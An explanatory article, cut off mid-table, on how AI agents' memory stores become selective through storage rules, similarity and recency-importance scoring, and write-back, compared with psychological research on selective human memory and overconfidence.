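# Retrieval and recall biases in the memory of AI agents

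## How does an AI agent remember, and where can its recall become selective?

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over several steps. It takes an action, such as running code, reads the result, and picks the next action. How the model responds to a text depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that are set during training and stay fixed in ordinary use. So an agent that spends an hour tracking down a software fault still has the same weights afterward. Whatever it worked out is in its context window, the text that the model can read at one time, and the next session starts without that text. Anthropic states in the documentation for Claude Code, its coding agent, that each session "begins with a fresh context window".

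Engineers get around the problem by keeping records outside the model. They give the agent a memory store, a collection of files or database entries that survives from one task to the next, and copy a few of those entries into the model's input when a new task arrives. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of work since 2022, formalizes this as a loop of writing, managing and reading. The basic unit is the episode, a record of what somebody asked for in one past task, what the agent did and how the task ended. Researchers call a store of episodes episodic memory, as distinct from semantic memory, which holds general facts. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a semantic memory that Paris is the capital of France.

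A memory store may hold thousands of episodes, but the model typically receives only a handful. If those episodes are disproportionately recent or successful, the model gets a skewed account of its own past, and nothing in the text indicates this.

### One question through the loop

EHRAgent is an agent that answers clinicians' plain-language questions about a hospital's electronic health records by writing and running code. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) ran it on 2,392 questions about the hospital dataset MIMIC-III, starting with 100 records in its memory.

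Suppose a clinician asks how many patients received a certain antibiotic within two days of admission. Before the model writes anything, a retrieval program compares the question with every stored question and picks the four closest. It adds those four to the prompt as worked examples, each with the code that answered it. The model then writes its own code, runs it, reads the resulting table or error message, revises the code if necessary, and gives a number.

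The clinician, a program that has the right answer, or the model itself then judges the outcome. When the model judges its own work, nobody outside has checked the verdict. If the run passes, the system adds the question and its code to the store as a new pair. If somebody asks about a different antibiotic the following week, the new pair may well be among the four the system retrieves.

### Similarity and top-k retrieval

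"Closest" has a precise meaning here. A text encoder, a small model separate from the agent, turns each question into an embedding: a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity. For two embeddings a and b,

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

where a · b multiplies the lists entry by entry and adds up the products, and |a| is the length of a as an arrow in space. Real embeddings run to hundreds of entries or more, but two are enough to see how it works. The arrows (3, 4) and (4, 3) both have length 5, their product is 24, and their similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. The arrows (3, 4) and (4, −3) stand at right angles and score 0.

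In top-k retrieval, the program computes this number, called the retrieval score, for every record in the store, sorts the records by it, and keeps the first k. In Xiong and colleagues' experiments, k was four for EHRAgent and one for AgentDriver, an agent that plans a car's path.

The score measures only how similar the new question is to the old one, not whether the old code gave the right answer. Amazon's commercial cloud service is similar in that it indexes episodes by the user's intent, according to AWS's *Episodic memory strategy*. Similar wording also doesn't guarantee that an old record will be useful. A question about patients' first admissions and one about their last admissions share nearly every word but need different code. *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (Lin, Ning and colleagues, 2025) lists poor ranking, which returns records that only appear similar, among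 the causes of memory errors.

### Trajectories and lessons

For each task, the store may hold anything from a full log to a short piece of advice. The full log, called a trajectory, records every action and observation step by step. For the antibiotic question, it would include every draft of the code, the error about a missing column, the fix, and the final table. The short piece of advice is called a lesson, and a model writes it after reading one or more trajectories. An example is "admission times are in a separate table, so join it before filtering by date." *From Storage to Experience* (2026), another survey, describes the field as moving from trajectories toward lessons, with an intermediate stage in which systems evaluate and refine their records.

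Software repair shows why people rewrite an agent's past experience before reusing it. According to *Reusing Past Repairs Through Hierarchical Trajectory Abstraction for Coding Agents* (2026), most repair agents discard what each run taught them, and those that keep summaries tend to paste them into the prompt unchanged, leaving the model to work out how an old fix applies to a new code base. *RETRACE* (2026) tested rewritten experience on 565 repairs from 101 software projects, all cases where a project's automatic build-and-test system had failed. With one pairing of agent and model, an agent given experience rewritten at three levels (the original developers' changes, a strategy for similar failures, and a pattern that carries across projects) fixed 31.9% of the cases on its first attempt. The same agent scored 12.3 points lower with no experience (about 19.6%), and slightly worse still,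 13.5 points lower, when it reused old repair plans directly (about 18.4%).

Lin and colleagues note that the summaries agents write can omit or distort crucial details. Lessons also rarely record how many runs they are based on. This matters more for selective recall, because advice a model wrote after one lucky run can read exactly like advice based on fifty.

### Memory in current products

In Claude Code, a commercial system, the model writes notes for itself as plain text files, a feature Anthropic calls auto memory. It saves four kinds of notes: facts about the user, corrections and approaches the user has confirmed, project decisions that the code does not reveal, and pointers to outside information. An index file lists them. At the start of a session, the program loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the index, whichever limit comes first, and the model opens the detailed files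 when it needs them. A note's position in the index therefore determines whether its entry is loaded at startup, whereas EHRAgent selects memories by similarity score.

The AWS service is closer to the textbook loop. It monitors a conversation for signs that a task has finished, then writes an episode with fields for the situation, intent, assessment, justification and reflection. In the background, it compares episodes and writes broader reflections, which are lessons in the sense above. AWS advises developers to have the agent search for the most similar episodes and reflections when it starts a new task.

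### Four points where selection enters

An AI agent's recall can become selective when the system stores information, when it ranks stored items for retrieval, when the model weighs what it reads, and when the model writes back to memory.

Recall can first become selective at storage, and later steps cannot undo this, because no ranking rule can retrieve an episode that the agent did not keep. Xiong and colleagues varied the rule that decides whether to keep or discard each run, while holding the questions constant. EHRAgent finished with 2,411 records when it kept every run, 1,881 when a language model screened the runs, and 1,012 when it kept only runs that matched the known answer. The last store has no record of the questions the agent got wrong. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), by contrast, describes a repair agent, SWE-Exp, that draws knowledge from both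 successful and failed repairs.

Commercial storage rules are often meant to keep memory tidy, but they have side effects that are hard to see. Claude Code's auto memory skips debugging fixes, on the grounds that the model can recover them from the code. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, leaves short-lived sessions out of its memory files, according to OpenAI's *Memories*. Some of those sessions were presumably short because the user saw the agent going wrong and gave up.

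Ranking then excludes far more records, keeping only four of 2,411, or about one in six hundred. Many systems also add terms to the retrieval score for how recent or important a record is, and some directly favour records of success. Chergui, Rezazadeh and colleagues (2025) write about agents that run mobile phone networks in *A Tutorial on Cognitive Biases in Agentic AI-Driven 6G Autonomous Networks*. They say basic retrieval policies "prioritize recent, high-reward episodes" along with matching contexts. They present this as ordinary design, but some pages later they list recency bias and survivorship bias (learning only from successes) among the faults of such agents.

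The weight that the model gives to a retrieved record is harder to determine, because no line of code sets it. Anthropic tells Claude Code users that the model treats memory as context and that nothing forces the model to follow it. If two standing instructions conflict, the model "may pick one arbitrarily". Lin and colleagues warn of the opposite problem, in which an agent assumes its memory is accurate and never checks it. The same system can show both problems at different times. Xiong and colleagues found that the more the current task resembles a stored one, the closer the agent's output comes to the stored output, a pattern they call experience-following. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (2026) describes regulating the influence of recalled episodes on reasoning as an open problem. The way episodes are presented probably matters too. AWS recommends that developers reduce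 similar successful episodes to a plain sequence of turns, so that the agent concentrates on the main steps. It suggests that developers review unsuccessful episodes by hand to find faults to fix in the agent's code.

Writing results back to memory can reinforce a bias. If EHRAgent retrieves a record with a faulty join, copies the join and stores the result, its memory then holds two faulty records instead of one, and the agent is more likely to retrieve one of them for the next similar question.

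Maintenance jobs that rewrite the whole store are a newer form of write-back. Anthropic launched one called dreaming in May 2026, announcing it in *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026). According to Anthropic's *Dreams*, the job reads an existing store and 1 to 100 past sessions, then produces a new store with duplicates merged and stale or contradicted entries replaced "with the latest value". Both steps are sensible, but they also change the evidence. If a method failed nine times and the job merges the nine notes into one, the count can be lost. Preferring the latest value settles every contradiction in favour of the newest observation, even when that observation was a fluke. The job leaves the original store unchanged, so a developer can compare the two stores.

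### The arithmetic of selective recall

A short formula covers all of this. Give each past episode x a recall weight r(x), which says how strongly it figures in what the model ends up reading. For an event A, such as "the method worked", the frequency that the recalled material suggests is

apparent frequency of A = (sum of r(x) over episodes that show A) / (sum of r(x) over all episodes)

This equals the true frequency multiplied by the ratio of the average r among episodes that show A to the average r among all episodes. The estimate is right when that ratio is 1, meaning that r is unrelated to A. Patchy recall therefore biases the estimate only when r is related to A.

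Take a method that succeeds 60% of the time, and suppose that failures come back at 30% of the rate of successes. Out of 100 episodes, 60 successes count in full and the 40 failures count as 12. The method appears to succeed

0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.3) = 0.6 / 0.72 = 83% of the time.

A larger store does not reduce this bias, since 1,000 episodes give 600 successes out of 720 records, the same 83%. A small sample can leave out failures entirely. If an agent draws four records independently from this biased pool, all four are successes 48% of the time, compared with 13% for a fair pool.

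The error is largest for methods that usually fail. With the same recall bias, a method that works 20% of the time appears to work 45% of the time, while one that works 80% of the time appears to work 93% of the time. If the bias differs between methods, the worse one can look better. For example, if an agent recalls all the failures of a method that works 75% of the time, that method looks worse than the one that works 60% of the time but appears to work 83% of the time.

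People build retrieval to help an agent with its next task, and selecting records can serve that purpose. Four pieces of working code are more useful to a clinician's agent than a representative sample of broken ones. Xiong and colleagues found that EHRAgent answered far more questions correctly with the strictly filtered store than with the complete one. Selection becomes a problem when the agent, or anyone reading its reports, treats those four records as evidence of how often the method works.

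A figure like 30% can arise without any one badly designed component, because the recall weight is roughly the chance that the system stores an episode, times the chance that it retrieves it, times the attention the model gives it. If a system stores failures at half the rate of successes and retrieves stored failures at 60% of the rate of stored successes, the weight is already 30%, even if the model gives both equal attention. Write-back applies the weight again. Suppose the system rebuilds its store from what it recalled, so that 83% of the new store is successes. If it then recalls from that store with the same bias, the apparent success rate rises to 94%, though the method has not improved.

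Chergui and colleagues, in their treatment of confirmation bias, describe a standard correction that weights each recalled item by p(x)/q(x), its true share of the past divided by its share of the recalled sample. In the example, each recalled failure then counts 1/0.3 times as much as a recalled success, so the 12 recalled failures count as 40 and the estimate returns to 60%. The correction requires knowing the recall rates, which few systems log. It also works only on failures that can still be recalled. If a failure was never stored, q is zero and there is nothing to reweight.

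## What is known about selective recall in people?

Few agent systems log how often each kind of record is retrieved, but psychologists have measured memory in people since the 1880s, when Hermann Ebbinghaus tested his own recall of nonsense syllables. Much of the later research is about why people recall some memories more easily than others, and what they infer from the ones they recall easily.

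### Judging frequency by ease of recall

People often judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Tversky and Kahneman named this the availability heuristic in *Availability* (1973). It usually works, because common things are easier to recall than rare ones. But ease of recall also depends on factors unrelated to frequency, such as fame.

To test this, they played students recorded lists of 39 names. Each list had 19 very famous people of one sex (Richard Nixon and Elizabeth Taylor, for example) and 20 less famous people of the other. Some students wrote down every name they could remember, averaging 12.3 of the 19 famous names and 8.4 of the 20 others. Another 99 students said whether the list held more men or more women, and 80 of them wrongly chose the sex with the famous names. Famous names made up 49% of each list but 59% of the names the first group recalled,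 so an estimate based on recall would wrongly put the sex with the famous names in the majority. However, different students did the recalling and the judging, so the experiment doesn't show that individual students based their judgments on the names they could recall.

Tversky and Kahneman's better-known test is weaker evidence. They asked 152 people whether each of five letters (K, L, N, R and V) is more common as the first or the third letter of a word. For most of the letters, 105 of the 152 chose first, though all five are more common in third place. This fits the theory, because words are easier to search for by their first letter. But only eight consonants are more common in third place, and Tversky and Kahneman chose all five letters from those eight. Someone who correctly reasoned that most consonants are more common in first place would therefore get every letter wrong.

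The way a question presents the evidence also matters. In one version of a probability problem, people saw a grid of six rows, each with five Xs and one O, and considered paths that pass through one symbol per row. Of 73 people, 54 thought that more paths consist entirely of Xs than contain exactly one O. In fact, 33% of paths are all Xs and 40% have exactly one O. Another group got the same problem as a card game in which five-sixths of the cards carry an X, and 71 of 82 people ranked the two outcomes correctly. Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that people tend to judge by availability when they see individual cases, while a stated proportion gives them a better basis for judgment. Even when offered a dollar for a correct answer, 38 of 50 students got the grid problem wrong.

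Later theorists have tried to derive the heuristic from how recall works. Gennaioli, Kwon, Shleifer and colleagues (2023) assume that a cue brings back similar experiences and that competing memories interfere with each other. In their model, people overestimate the probability of an unlikely event when the question mentions it and neglect the event otherwise.

### The end of the list

The standard demonstration of recency uses word lists. In 1962 the psychologist Bennet Murdock showed 103 students lists of 10 to 40 words, at one word every second or every two seconds, and asked them to recall the words in any order. Simply Psychology's *Serial Position Effect* reports that the chance of recall was high for the first few words, low and flat through the middle, and rose again over the last eight. This pattern is called the serial position curve. The rise at the end appeared even in 40-word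 lists.

This kind of recency is short-lived. In 1966 Murray Glanzer and Anita Cunitz had soldiers count aloud for 30 seconds between the last word and the recall test, and the advantage of the last few words disappeared. Recall of the early words hardly changed. Glanzer and Cunitz concluded that the last words were still in a short-term store, while the early ones had reached long-term memory. Psychologists still disagree about whether explaining the curve requires two separate stores. Either way, this effect can't explain why people remember last month better than last year, because half a minute of counting removes it.

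### Why favouring recent memories can be efficient

Over days and months, people also lose old memories faster than new ones, and *Reflections of the Environment in Memory* (Anderson and Schooler, 1991) gives a good argument that they should. Searching memory takes effort, so a system with a huge number of memories should first try the ones most likely to be needed and stop when the rest aren't worth considering. Let p be the probability that a memory is needed now, G the gain from retrieving it, and C the effort of considering it. The search should stop once pG falls below C.

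To see how p depends on past use, Anderson and Schooler used three records of the demands on memory in daily life: the words in New York Times headlines over 730 days, the words parents said to children, and the senders of the e-mail Anderson received from 1985 to 1989. For each, they took a window of 100 days (or 100 utterances) and checked which words or senders appeared next.

Past frequency predicted future need almost perfectly. A word that had been in the headlines on 20 of the last 100 days had about a 20% chance of appearing the next day. The chance was somewhat lower than the past share for the parents' words (0.76 times the share) and for e-mail senders (0.9 times), because new words and senders kept appearing.

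Recency also predicted need. The odds that an item would turn up fell as a power of the time T since its last appearance:

odds = A × T^(−d)

with d at 0.73 for headlines, 0.77 for parents' speech and 0.83 for e-mail. Their fitted line for headlines implies a chance of about 12% for a word last printed one day ago, 2.6% after ten days and 0.5% after a hundred.

Human forgetting also follows a power law. Ebbinghaus measured how much effort he saved when he relearned a list, and the savings fell with the delay T as T^(−0.126), for delays from 20 minutes to 31 days. This exponent is much smaller than the other curve's, but the theory predicts only that both curves follow a power law.

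Whether the odds follow a power law or an exponential curve makes a large difference for old memories. In a power law, a tenfold longer wait always divides the odds by the same number, which is 5.4 for headlines. In exponential decay, each day lowers the odds by the same fraction. An exponential curve that matched the headline data at one day and ten days would make the odds at a hundred days 20 million times lower than at ten. None of the three sources fitted an exponential curve.

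The spacing of past uses matters too. Anderson and Schooler looked at words that appeared in headlines exactly twice in 100 days. If the second appearance was recent, the word was more likely to return when the two had been close together, but if it was long ago, the word was more likely to return when they had been far apart. A burst of headlines that ended two months ago probably belongs to a finished story. Experiments on human memory show the same reversal.

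Anderson and Schooler believe that memory has this form because the environment does, though they allow that the match could be a coincidence. Their evidence supports using recency to predict what someone will need next, but not to estimate how often things happen. A reader who easily recalls last week's plane crash is prepared for the next article about it but may misjudge how often planes crash. The stopping rule also includes G, the gain. A system that ranks memories only by recency and frequency will miss a memory of a rare disaster, which is unlikely to be needed but may be extremely valuable when it is.

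### Memory for success

People's recall apparently depends on whether a memory is flattering, a factor that need probability leaves out. In an experiment published by the economist Florian Zimmermann in 2020, people took an IQ test and received three noisy signals of how they had done compared with others. A month later, those who had received bad news were roughly 20% more likely to say they couldn't recall it, even though another answer would have paid better, according to Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack (2024), in *Selective-Memory Equilibrium*. Inattention can't explain the gap, because everyone could recall the signals right after receiving them. Zimmermann also found that paying people for accurate beliefs weakened the bias, which suggests that it is motivated.

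In *Persistent Overconfidence and Biased Memory*, Huffman, Raymond and Shvets (2022) studied about 230 store managers at a chain of food and beverage shops. The managers had far more chance to learn than people who take a single IQ test in a laboratory. Every quarter they competed in a tournament for bonuses with a median of 22% of base pay, and afterward the company sent every manager the full ranking. The researchers asked the managers to predict their place in the coming tournament and to recall their result in one whose ranking had come out about two months before. They then checked both answers against company records.

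Judged against a statistical forecast based on past rankings, 48% of managers were overconfident and 21% were underconfident. The average prediction was too high by about half a quintile, or a tenth of the ranking. Experienced managers were about as overconfident as the rest, despite years of feedback.

The top performers remembered their results accurately. Managers below the very top made many errors, mostly in their own favour. Some of this skew is unavoidable, because someone at the bottom of a ranking can only err upward. But if the errors were random, the top performers should often have remembered their rank as lower than it was. The managers with the most inflated memories were also especially likely to predict too high a rank.

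The link between biased memory and overconfidence is a correlation. Huffman and colleagues point out that biased memories may cause the overconfidence, or that a wish to think well of oneself may cause both. They also built a model in which managers learn rationally from their rankings. It did not fit the data, but a version with biased memory did. The overconfident managers did not perform worse than the others.

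Investors show a similar pattern. Walters and Fernbach (2021), in *Investor memory of past performance is positively biased and predicts overconfidence*, asked investors to recall the returns on their most important recent trades and then look up the actual returns. The investors remembered their returns as higher than they had been, and those with larger errors were more overconfident and traded more often. The project included about 900 investors in three studies, with 401 in the first, according to The Conversation's *Why are investors so cocky?*

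In the second study, investors distorted the returns they remembered and were also more likely to forget losing trades altogether. Each bias was independently linked to overconfidence. Fudenberg and colleagues put the difference in forgetting at 10% and report that investors became less overconfident when they relied less on memory.

The clearest evidence that memory affects later choices comes from an experiment by Katrin Gödker, Peiran Jiao and Paul Smeets. Participants remembered too many good outcomes and too few bad ones from investments they had chosen. They became too optimistic about those investments and more often reinvested in bad ones.

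### Selective-memory equilibrium

Even a lot of experience doesn't always correct these biases, and Fudenberg and colleagues worked out when it fails to. In their model, a person repeatedly sees a situation, takes an action and observes an outcome. A memory function m gives each experience a probability of being recalled later. Whenever the person has to act, they update their beliefs as if the experiences they recall were the only ones they'd had, then choose the action that looks best.

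A selective-memory equilibrium is a way of acting that keeps looking best under these conditions. The action produces outcomes, the person remembers a skewed selection of them, and the beliefs that fit this selection recommend the same action again. For a single situation and action, the fitted beliefs are the probabilities p(y) that maximize

sum over outcomes y of m(y) × p*(y) × log p(y)

where p*(y) is the true probability of outcome y. Like the recall weight r, m distorts the long-run belief only if it favours some outcomes over others, and in that case more experience makes the person surer of the wrong answer. The main theorem says that if behaviour settles down at all, it settles on an equilibrium of this kind. The result also holds for people who know that they forget things but don't realize that their forgetting is selective.

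Their example is a person who passes a certain test half the time, remembers every pass, and remembers each failure with probability f = 0.8. The long-run belief is

p = p* / (p* + (1 − p*) × f) = 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.4) = 5/9

or about 56%, which is the weighted-recall formula with a weight of 1 for passes and 0.8 for failures. Suppose each attempt costs 0.53 and a pass pays 1. The person expects to gain about 0.03 per attempt, actually loses 0.03 on average, and goes on taking the test forever.

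Economists had often modelled overconfidence as a false belief that no evidence can change. In this example, a person with such a belief is certain they have a 5/9 chance of passing the test. In a stable environment, this person and the forgetful one both take the test and keep taking it, so an observer who saw only their choices couldn't tell them apart.

They differ when the feedback changes. Suppose an examiner starts pairing bad results with praise for something unrelated, which managers call a feedback sandwich. The praise doesn't change a fixed belief. But if it makes the failures less unpleasant to remember, f goes up. At f = 0.9, the forgetful person's belief drops to 0.5/0.95, or about 52.6%, which is below the cost of 0.53, so this person stops taking the test. Fudenberg and colleagues cite an experiment in which people performed better after mixed feedback like this, though better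 performance is only indirect evidence about memory.

Selective memory can also distort what people believe about others. Suppose the same person shares a project equally with a coworker of equal ability, and correctly remembers half the project's outcomes as successes. Someone who believes their own ability is 56% can explain a 50% success rate only by believing the coworker's is 44%. If they can choose how much to delegate, they delegate less. The coworker then has less influence on the results, so the person needs an even lower opinion of the coworker to explain them, and delegates even less. The store managers partly fit this pattern. The overconfident ones hired fewer assistant managers and, in an experiment, gave employees less discretion.

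Factors other than pleasantness can also affect m. In the model, a mildly cautious person who remembers extreme outcomes best, whether good or bad, can act like a very cautious one and turn down a gamble that they would accept with perfect memory.

### When the record itself misleads

Even people with perfect memories could still have a biased record of their options, because their choices determine what they experience. The standard example is the hot stove effect, in which someone who has a bad early experience with an option avoids it, and so never has the experiences that would correct the impression. Jerker Denrell and James March described the effect in 2001 and named it after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on any stove lid again, even a cold one.

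The effect can be large. Suppose a new method works 60% of the time and the old one works 50% of the time. A person with perfect memory uses the new method as long as at least half of their own attempts with it have succeeded, and otherwise returns to the old one for good. Four in ten such people drop the better method after the first try, and two-thirds eventually abandon it, because the chance that failures ever outnumber successes is 0.4/0.6. They keep their low estimates because they stop trying the method. Only people who were lucky early on continue long enough for their estimates to become accurate.

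Denrell and March concluded that learning from experience leads people to avoid risky options and new options that would improve with practice. This error is pessimistic, whereas the managers and investors erred toward optimism. A person can easily make both errors, overrating the methods they use and underrating the ones they gave up.

Outcome bias affects how people judge an experience, so it can distort their record of it even if they recall everything. In 1988 Jonathan Baron and John Hershey asked students to rate decisions that other people had made under uncertainty. In one case, a physician went ahead with a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and probably prolong his life, but that kills 8% of patients. The man recovered in some versions and died in others. Students rated the decision as better when he recovered, though the physician had known the same things either way.

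If 100 physicians made that decision, about 92 would remember it as a good one and 8 as a mistake. Each physician would have only one case to go on, so the memory would reflect luck at least as much as judgement. Someone who saw all 100 cases could work out the real odds.

### How far the comparison with software goes

Fudenberg and colleagues take the memory function in selective-memory equilibrium as given, and their mathematics makes no reference to wishes or self-esteem. An AI agent's storage and ranking rules also amount to a memory function. In another version of the model, a person either remembers an experience just after it happens and keeps it forever, or loses it forever. This version has the same equilibria and is close to what a storage filter does. The EHRAgent store that kept only correct runs is the extreme case, with f = 0. A model that treated that store as its complete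 history would infer that it had never failed.

Retrieval by similarity alone looks much safer in this framework. If the chance of recall depends only on how similar two situations are, and the person doesn't rule out the truth at the start, they eventually learn the true consequences of whatever they keep doing. In this setting, bias lasts only if the chance of recall depends on the action or the outcome, as when a system gives extra weight to records of success.

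That result applies to the long run, though, and assumes that each experience is recalled independently of the others. Over time the person recalls more and more experiences, and chance variation averages out. An agent that retrieves four records at a time still retrieves only four after ten years, and another record can be included only by replacing one of them. People's recall also varies from day to day, so a person may remember something they couldn't recall the day before. A top-k search returns the same four records for the same question until somebody changes the store, so it keeps leaving out the record ranked fifth.

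The comparison between people and agents is weakest on motive. Huffman and colleagues interpret their results as evidence that people distort their memories because confidence feels good or helps them work harder. Most of an agent's selection can be explained by rules that designers wrote, usually to save space or to supply examples that work, and a developer can read those rules, change them and compare the results. Paying people for accuracy and giving them gentler feedback can help because these remedies address the motive, but attaching praise to an agent's failed run would not move it up a ranking that compares only the wording of the questions.

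Some of the selection happens inside the model, for instance when it selects what to put in a lesson or which of four records to rely on. This could be measured as in the investor studies, by asking for the remembered result first and then comparing it with the full log. Walters and Fernbach could separate distorted memories from missing ones only because the investors' actual returns were still available.

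## Why do recent and vivid episodes rank so high?

Recent and vivid episodes rank high mainly because designers award points for both. The best-known formula comes from *Generative Agents* (Park, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023), which describes a simulated small town of 25 characters, each run by a language model. The program saved everything a character noticed as a list of short observations, from setting out pastries to a chat about an election. The list soon grew longer than the model could read, so a retrieval score determined which observations went into the prompt.

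The simulation is old by the standards of the field, but *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026) reports that most retrieval-based memories still rely on the formula.

### Adding up recency, importance and relevance

The score has three terms:

score = recency + importance + relevance

Recency starts at 1 and falls by 0.5% for each hour of game time since the program last retrieved the memory, so after t hours it is 0.995^t. Importance is a rating from 1 to 10 that the model assigns when the program saves the memory. Relevance is the cosine similarity between the memory and the current situation. Park and colleagues rescale each term to between 0 and 1 and weight them equally.

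Take an agent that has to move a customer database to a new server. A month ago it tried a similar move and lost some records. Yesterday it moved a folder of images without trouble. Leaving out the rescaling, and with made-up values for relevance and importance, the two episodes score as follows:

| Episode | Relevance | Importance | Recency | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed database move, 30 days old | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.995^720 = 0.03 | 1.43 |
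| Successful image move, 1 day old | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.995^24 = 0.89 | 1.79 |

The image folder episode ranks first, even though the failed move is much more relevant to the task and slightly more important. If only one episode fits in the prompt, the agent starts work with no warning that records can go missing.

Age matters this much because the recency score halves about every 138 hours, or just under six days. The failure would have ranked first if it had been less than about eight days old. After a month the recency score is close to zero, so a memory from last month and one from last year get almost the same score for recency. Age can lower a memory's total score by at most one point, and relevance can raise it by at most one point. An old memory that matches the task perfectly can therefore only tie with an equally important new one that is unrelated to the task.

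The rescaling makes the outcome harder to predict, because it sets the lowest value of each term to 0 and the highest to 1. Suppose the stored memories range from 0.1 to 1 in importance and from 0 to 1 in recency. If their relevance ranges from 0 to 0.9, the success still scores higher, at 1.78 to 1.47. But if every stored job somewhat resembles the current one, so that relevance ranges from 0.4 to 0.9, the rescaling stretches the differences in relevance and the failure scores higher, at 1.47 to 1.42. The other stored memories can therefore affect which of the two episodes the agent recalls.

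### A clock that restarts with each use

The formula bases recency on the time since a memory was last retrieved, so each retrieval resets its recency to 1. A memory that the agent retrieves often therefore keeps a high recency score, even if it was formed long ago.

Restarting an episode's recency clock each time it is retrieved can turn a small lead into a large one. Suppose an agent saves a success and a failure at the same moment, with equal importance, and the success is more relevant to a daily task by 0.02. If the agent retrieves one episode a day, it picks the success every day and restarts that episode's clock each time. A week after both were saved, the success has a recency of 0.89 and the failure 0.43, so the success's lead has grown from 0.02 to 0.48. If the task then changes, the failure has to be more relevant than the success by 0.46 before the agent retrieves it.

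Anderson and Schooler found that recently used information is more likely to be needed again, which gives the design some support. But they measured demand that came from outside the memory system, such as which words a newspaper printed. *Generative Agents* measures recency from the last time its own ranking rule picked a memory, so a memory can look useful just because it ranked well before.

A newer system, *EVOLVEMEM* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026), avoids part of this problem. It still adds importance and recency to the relevance score, but it also adds a bonus that grows whenever a new question mentions the people, places or things in a memory, up to a cap. The memory of a failed database move would therefore gain some of this bonus each time somebody asked about that database, until it reached the cap, even if another episode ranked higher. Memories about popular topics still gain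 an advantage over those about unpopular ones.

### How importance scores bring in vividness

Psychologists call something salient if it stands out and attracts attention. Memory stores usually represent salience with the importance rating. Park and colleagues ask the model to rate how poignant each memory is likely to be, on a scale from "purely mundane" (brushing teeth) to "extremely poignant" (a breakup or a college acceptance). The model gives cleaning up a room a 2 and asking a crush out an 8.

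This scale was written for events in the lives of fictional characters, and it suits an agent at work less well. The model rates a memory only once, when the program saves it, usually before anyone knows the event's consequences. For example, it might rate deleting an apparently unused folder a 2, and that rating would stay the same even if the folder turned out a week later to have held the only copy of a contract.

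Poignant events can also reach later prompts through reflections, which are close to what other systems call lessons. The model writes reflections whenever the importance scores of recent events add up to more than 150, and the program stores them for retrieval. It takes about 19 events rated 8 to pass that threshold, or about 75 events rated 2. An eventful day therefore produces more reflections than a quiet one, regardless of how much there was to learn from each.

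Some recent designs weight importance even more heavily. *AURA* (2026) describes an agent that gives importance a weight of 0.4 and recency and relevance 0.3 each. If no model is available to rate importance, the program looks for emotional keywords instead. A plain error code would presumably score low, however much damage the error had caused.

Models seem able to imitate how people rate memories. In *Towards the "Digital Me"* (2025), GPT-4o rated 22 example memories on a scale from 0 to 10, and its ratings fell within one standard deviation of those from 73 people. This test is lenient if people disagree a lot, and it measures only whether the ratings look human. People remember vivid things partly for reasons that have little to do with the next task, so an agent with human-like ratings may well rank vivid memories too high for the task.

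The poignancy scale measures how intense an event was, and it gives one bad event and one good event as examples of the extreme. A disaster and a triumph can therefore get the same rating. Rating negative events higher would be one way to make failures rank higher in retrieval.

In the database example, this adjustment would have to be large. The failed move would outrank yesterday's success only if its importance were at least 0.86, which means a rating of 9 out of 10. An 8, the rating for asking a crush out, would not quite be enough.

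A rating that high causes problems in later tasks, because importance never fades in this formula. If a later task has almost nothing to do with databases, the failed move might have a relevance of only 0.1, but with an importance of 0.9 it still scores 1.03. A routine record of the same age that fits the new task well, with relevance 0.7 and importance 0.2, scores 0.93 and ranks lower. *Memory That Looks Forward*, a 2026 paper on personal memory systems, reports the same failure in practice. When the system's designers added salience to similarity, important but off-topic items crowded into the results.

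They switched to multiplying:

score = similarity × (1 + 0.3 × salience)

Salience now raises a score by at most 30%. If we use the importance ratings from the example as salience, the old failure gets 0.1 × 1.27 = 0.13 and the routine record gets 0.7 × 1.06 = 0.74. A vivid memory can still outrank a slightly better match, but an irrelevant one stays near the bottom. The paper's experiments switched off importance and recency to isolate a different feature, so they don't measure how much this change helps.

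*PsychoAgent* (2026) gets a similar effect in two steps. The program first collects memories relevant to the situation, then reorders them by emotional significance. With the memories, number of retrieved items, prompt and model held constant, the reordering raised the retrieval of critical memories by 0.433. The test covered only three scenarios, so it is little more than a demonstration. The paper predicts that ranking by emotional significance should help most when an important memory and the current task use different words, and do harm when an intense but irrelevant memory ranks too high.

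Deleting memories by importance is riskier than ranking them by importance, because a memory that ranks low for one question can rank higher for the next only if it is still stored. *Memory That Looks Forward* cites earlier work in which deletion by importance removed constraints first. This is plausible because a rule like "never restart this server during business hours" sounds dull compared with the story of an outage.

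### A preference for the last result

A model can favour recent evidence even without retrieval. Horowitz and Plonsky (2025), in *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, had models and people play the same simple game. A player chooses between options A and B 100 times without being told the odds. After every choice, the player sees the payoffs of both options, so they don't need to explore.

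In the first of four versions, A always pays 0, while B pays 1 point 90% of the time and loses 10 points the rest of the time. B looks good in most rounds but loses 0.1 points on average. The second reverses the signs, so B usually loses 1 point but occasionally wins 10, and is worth choosing. In the third, both options pay off in the same rounds, with A paying 6 and B paying 8. In the fourth, exactly one option pays in each round, either 6 from A or 9 from B.

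Horowitz and Plonsky tested GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, with 40 runs per version for each model and format. In one format the history built up as an ordinary conversation, and in the other every prompt included a full list of past results. They also recruited 110 people, who each played one version. They checked how often each player's choices matched each of two rules. The last-outcome rule picks the option that paid more in the previous round, and the best-average rule picks the option that has paid more on average so far.

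| Player | Matches last-outcome rule | Matches best-average rule |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, conversation | 91% | 57% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, full list | 84% | 67% |
| GPT-4o mini, full list | 82% | 61% |
| GPT-4o mini, conversation | 78% | 51% |
| People | 67% | 65% |

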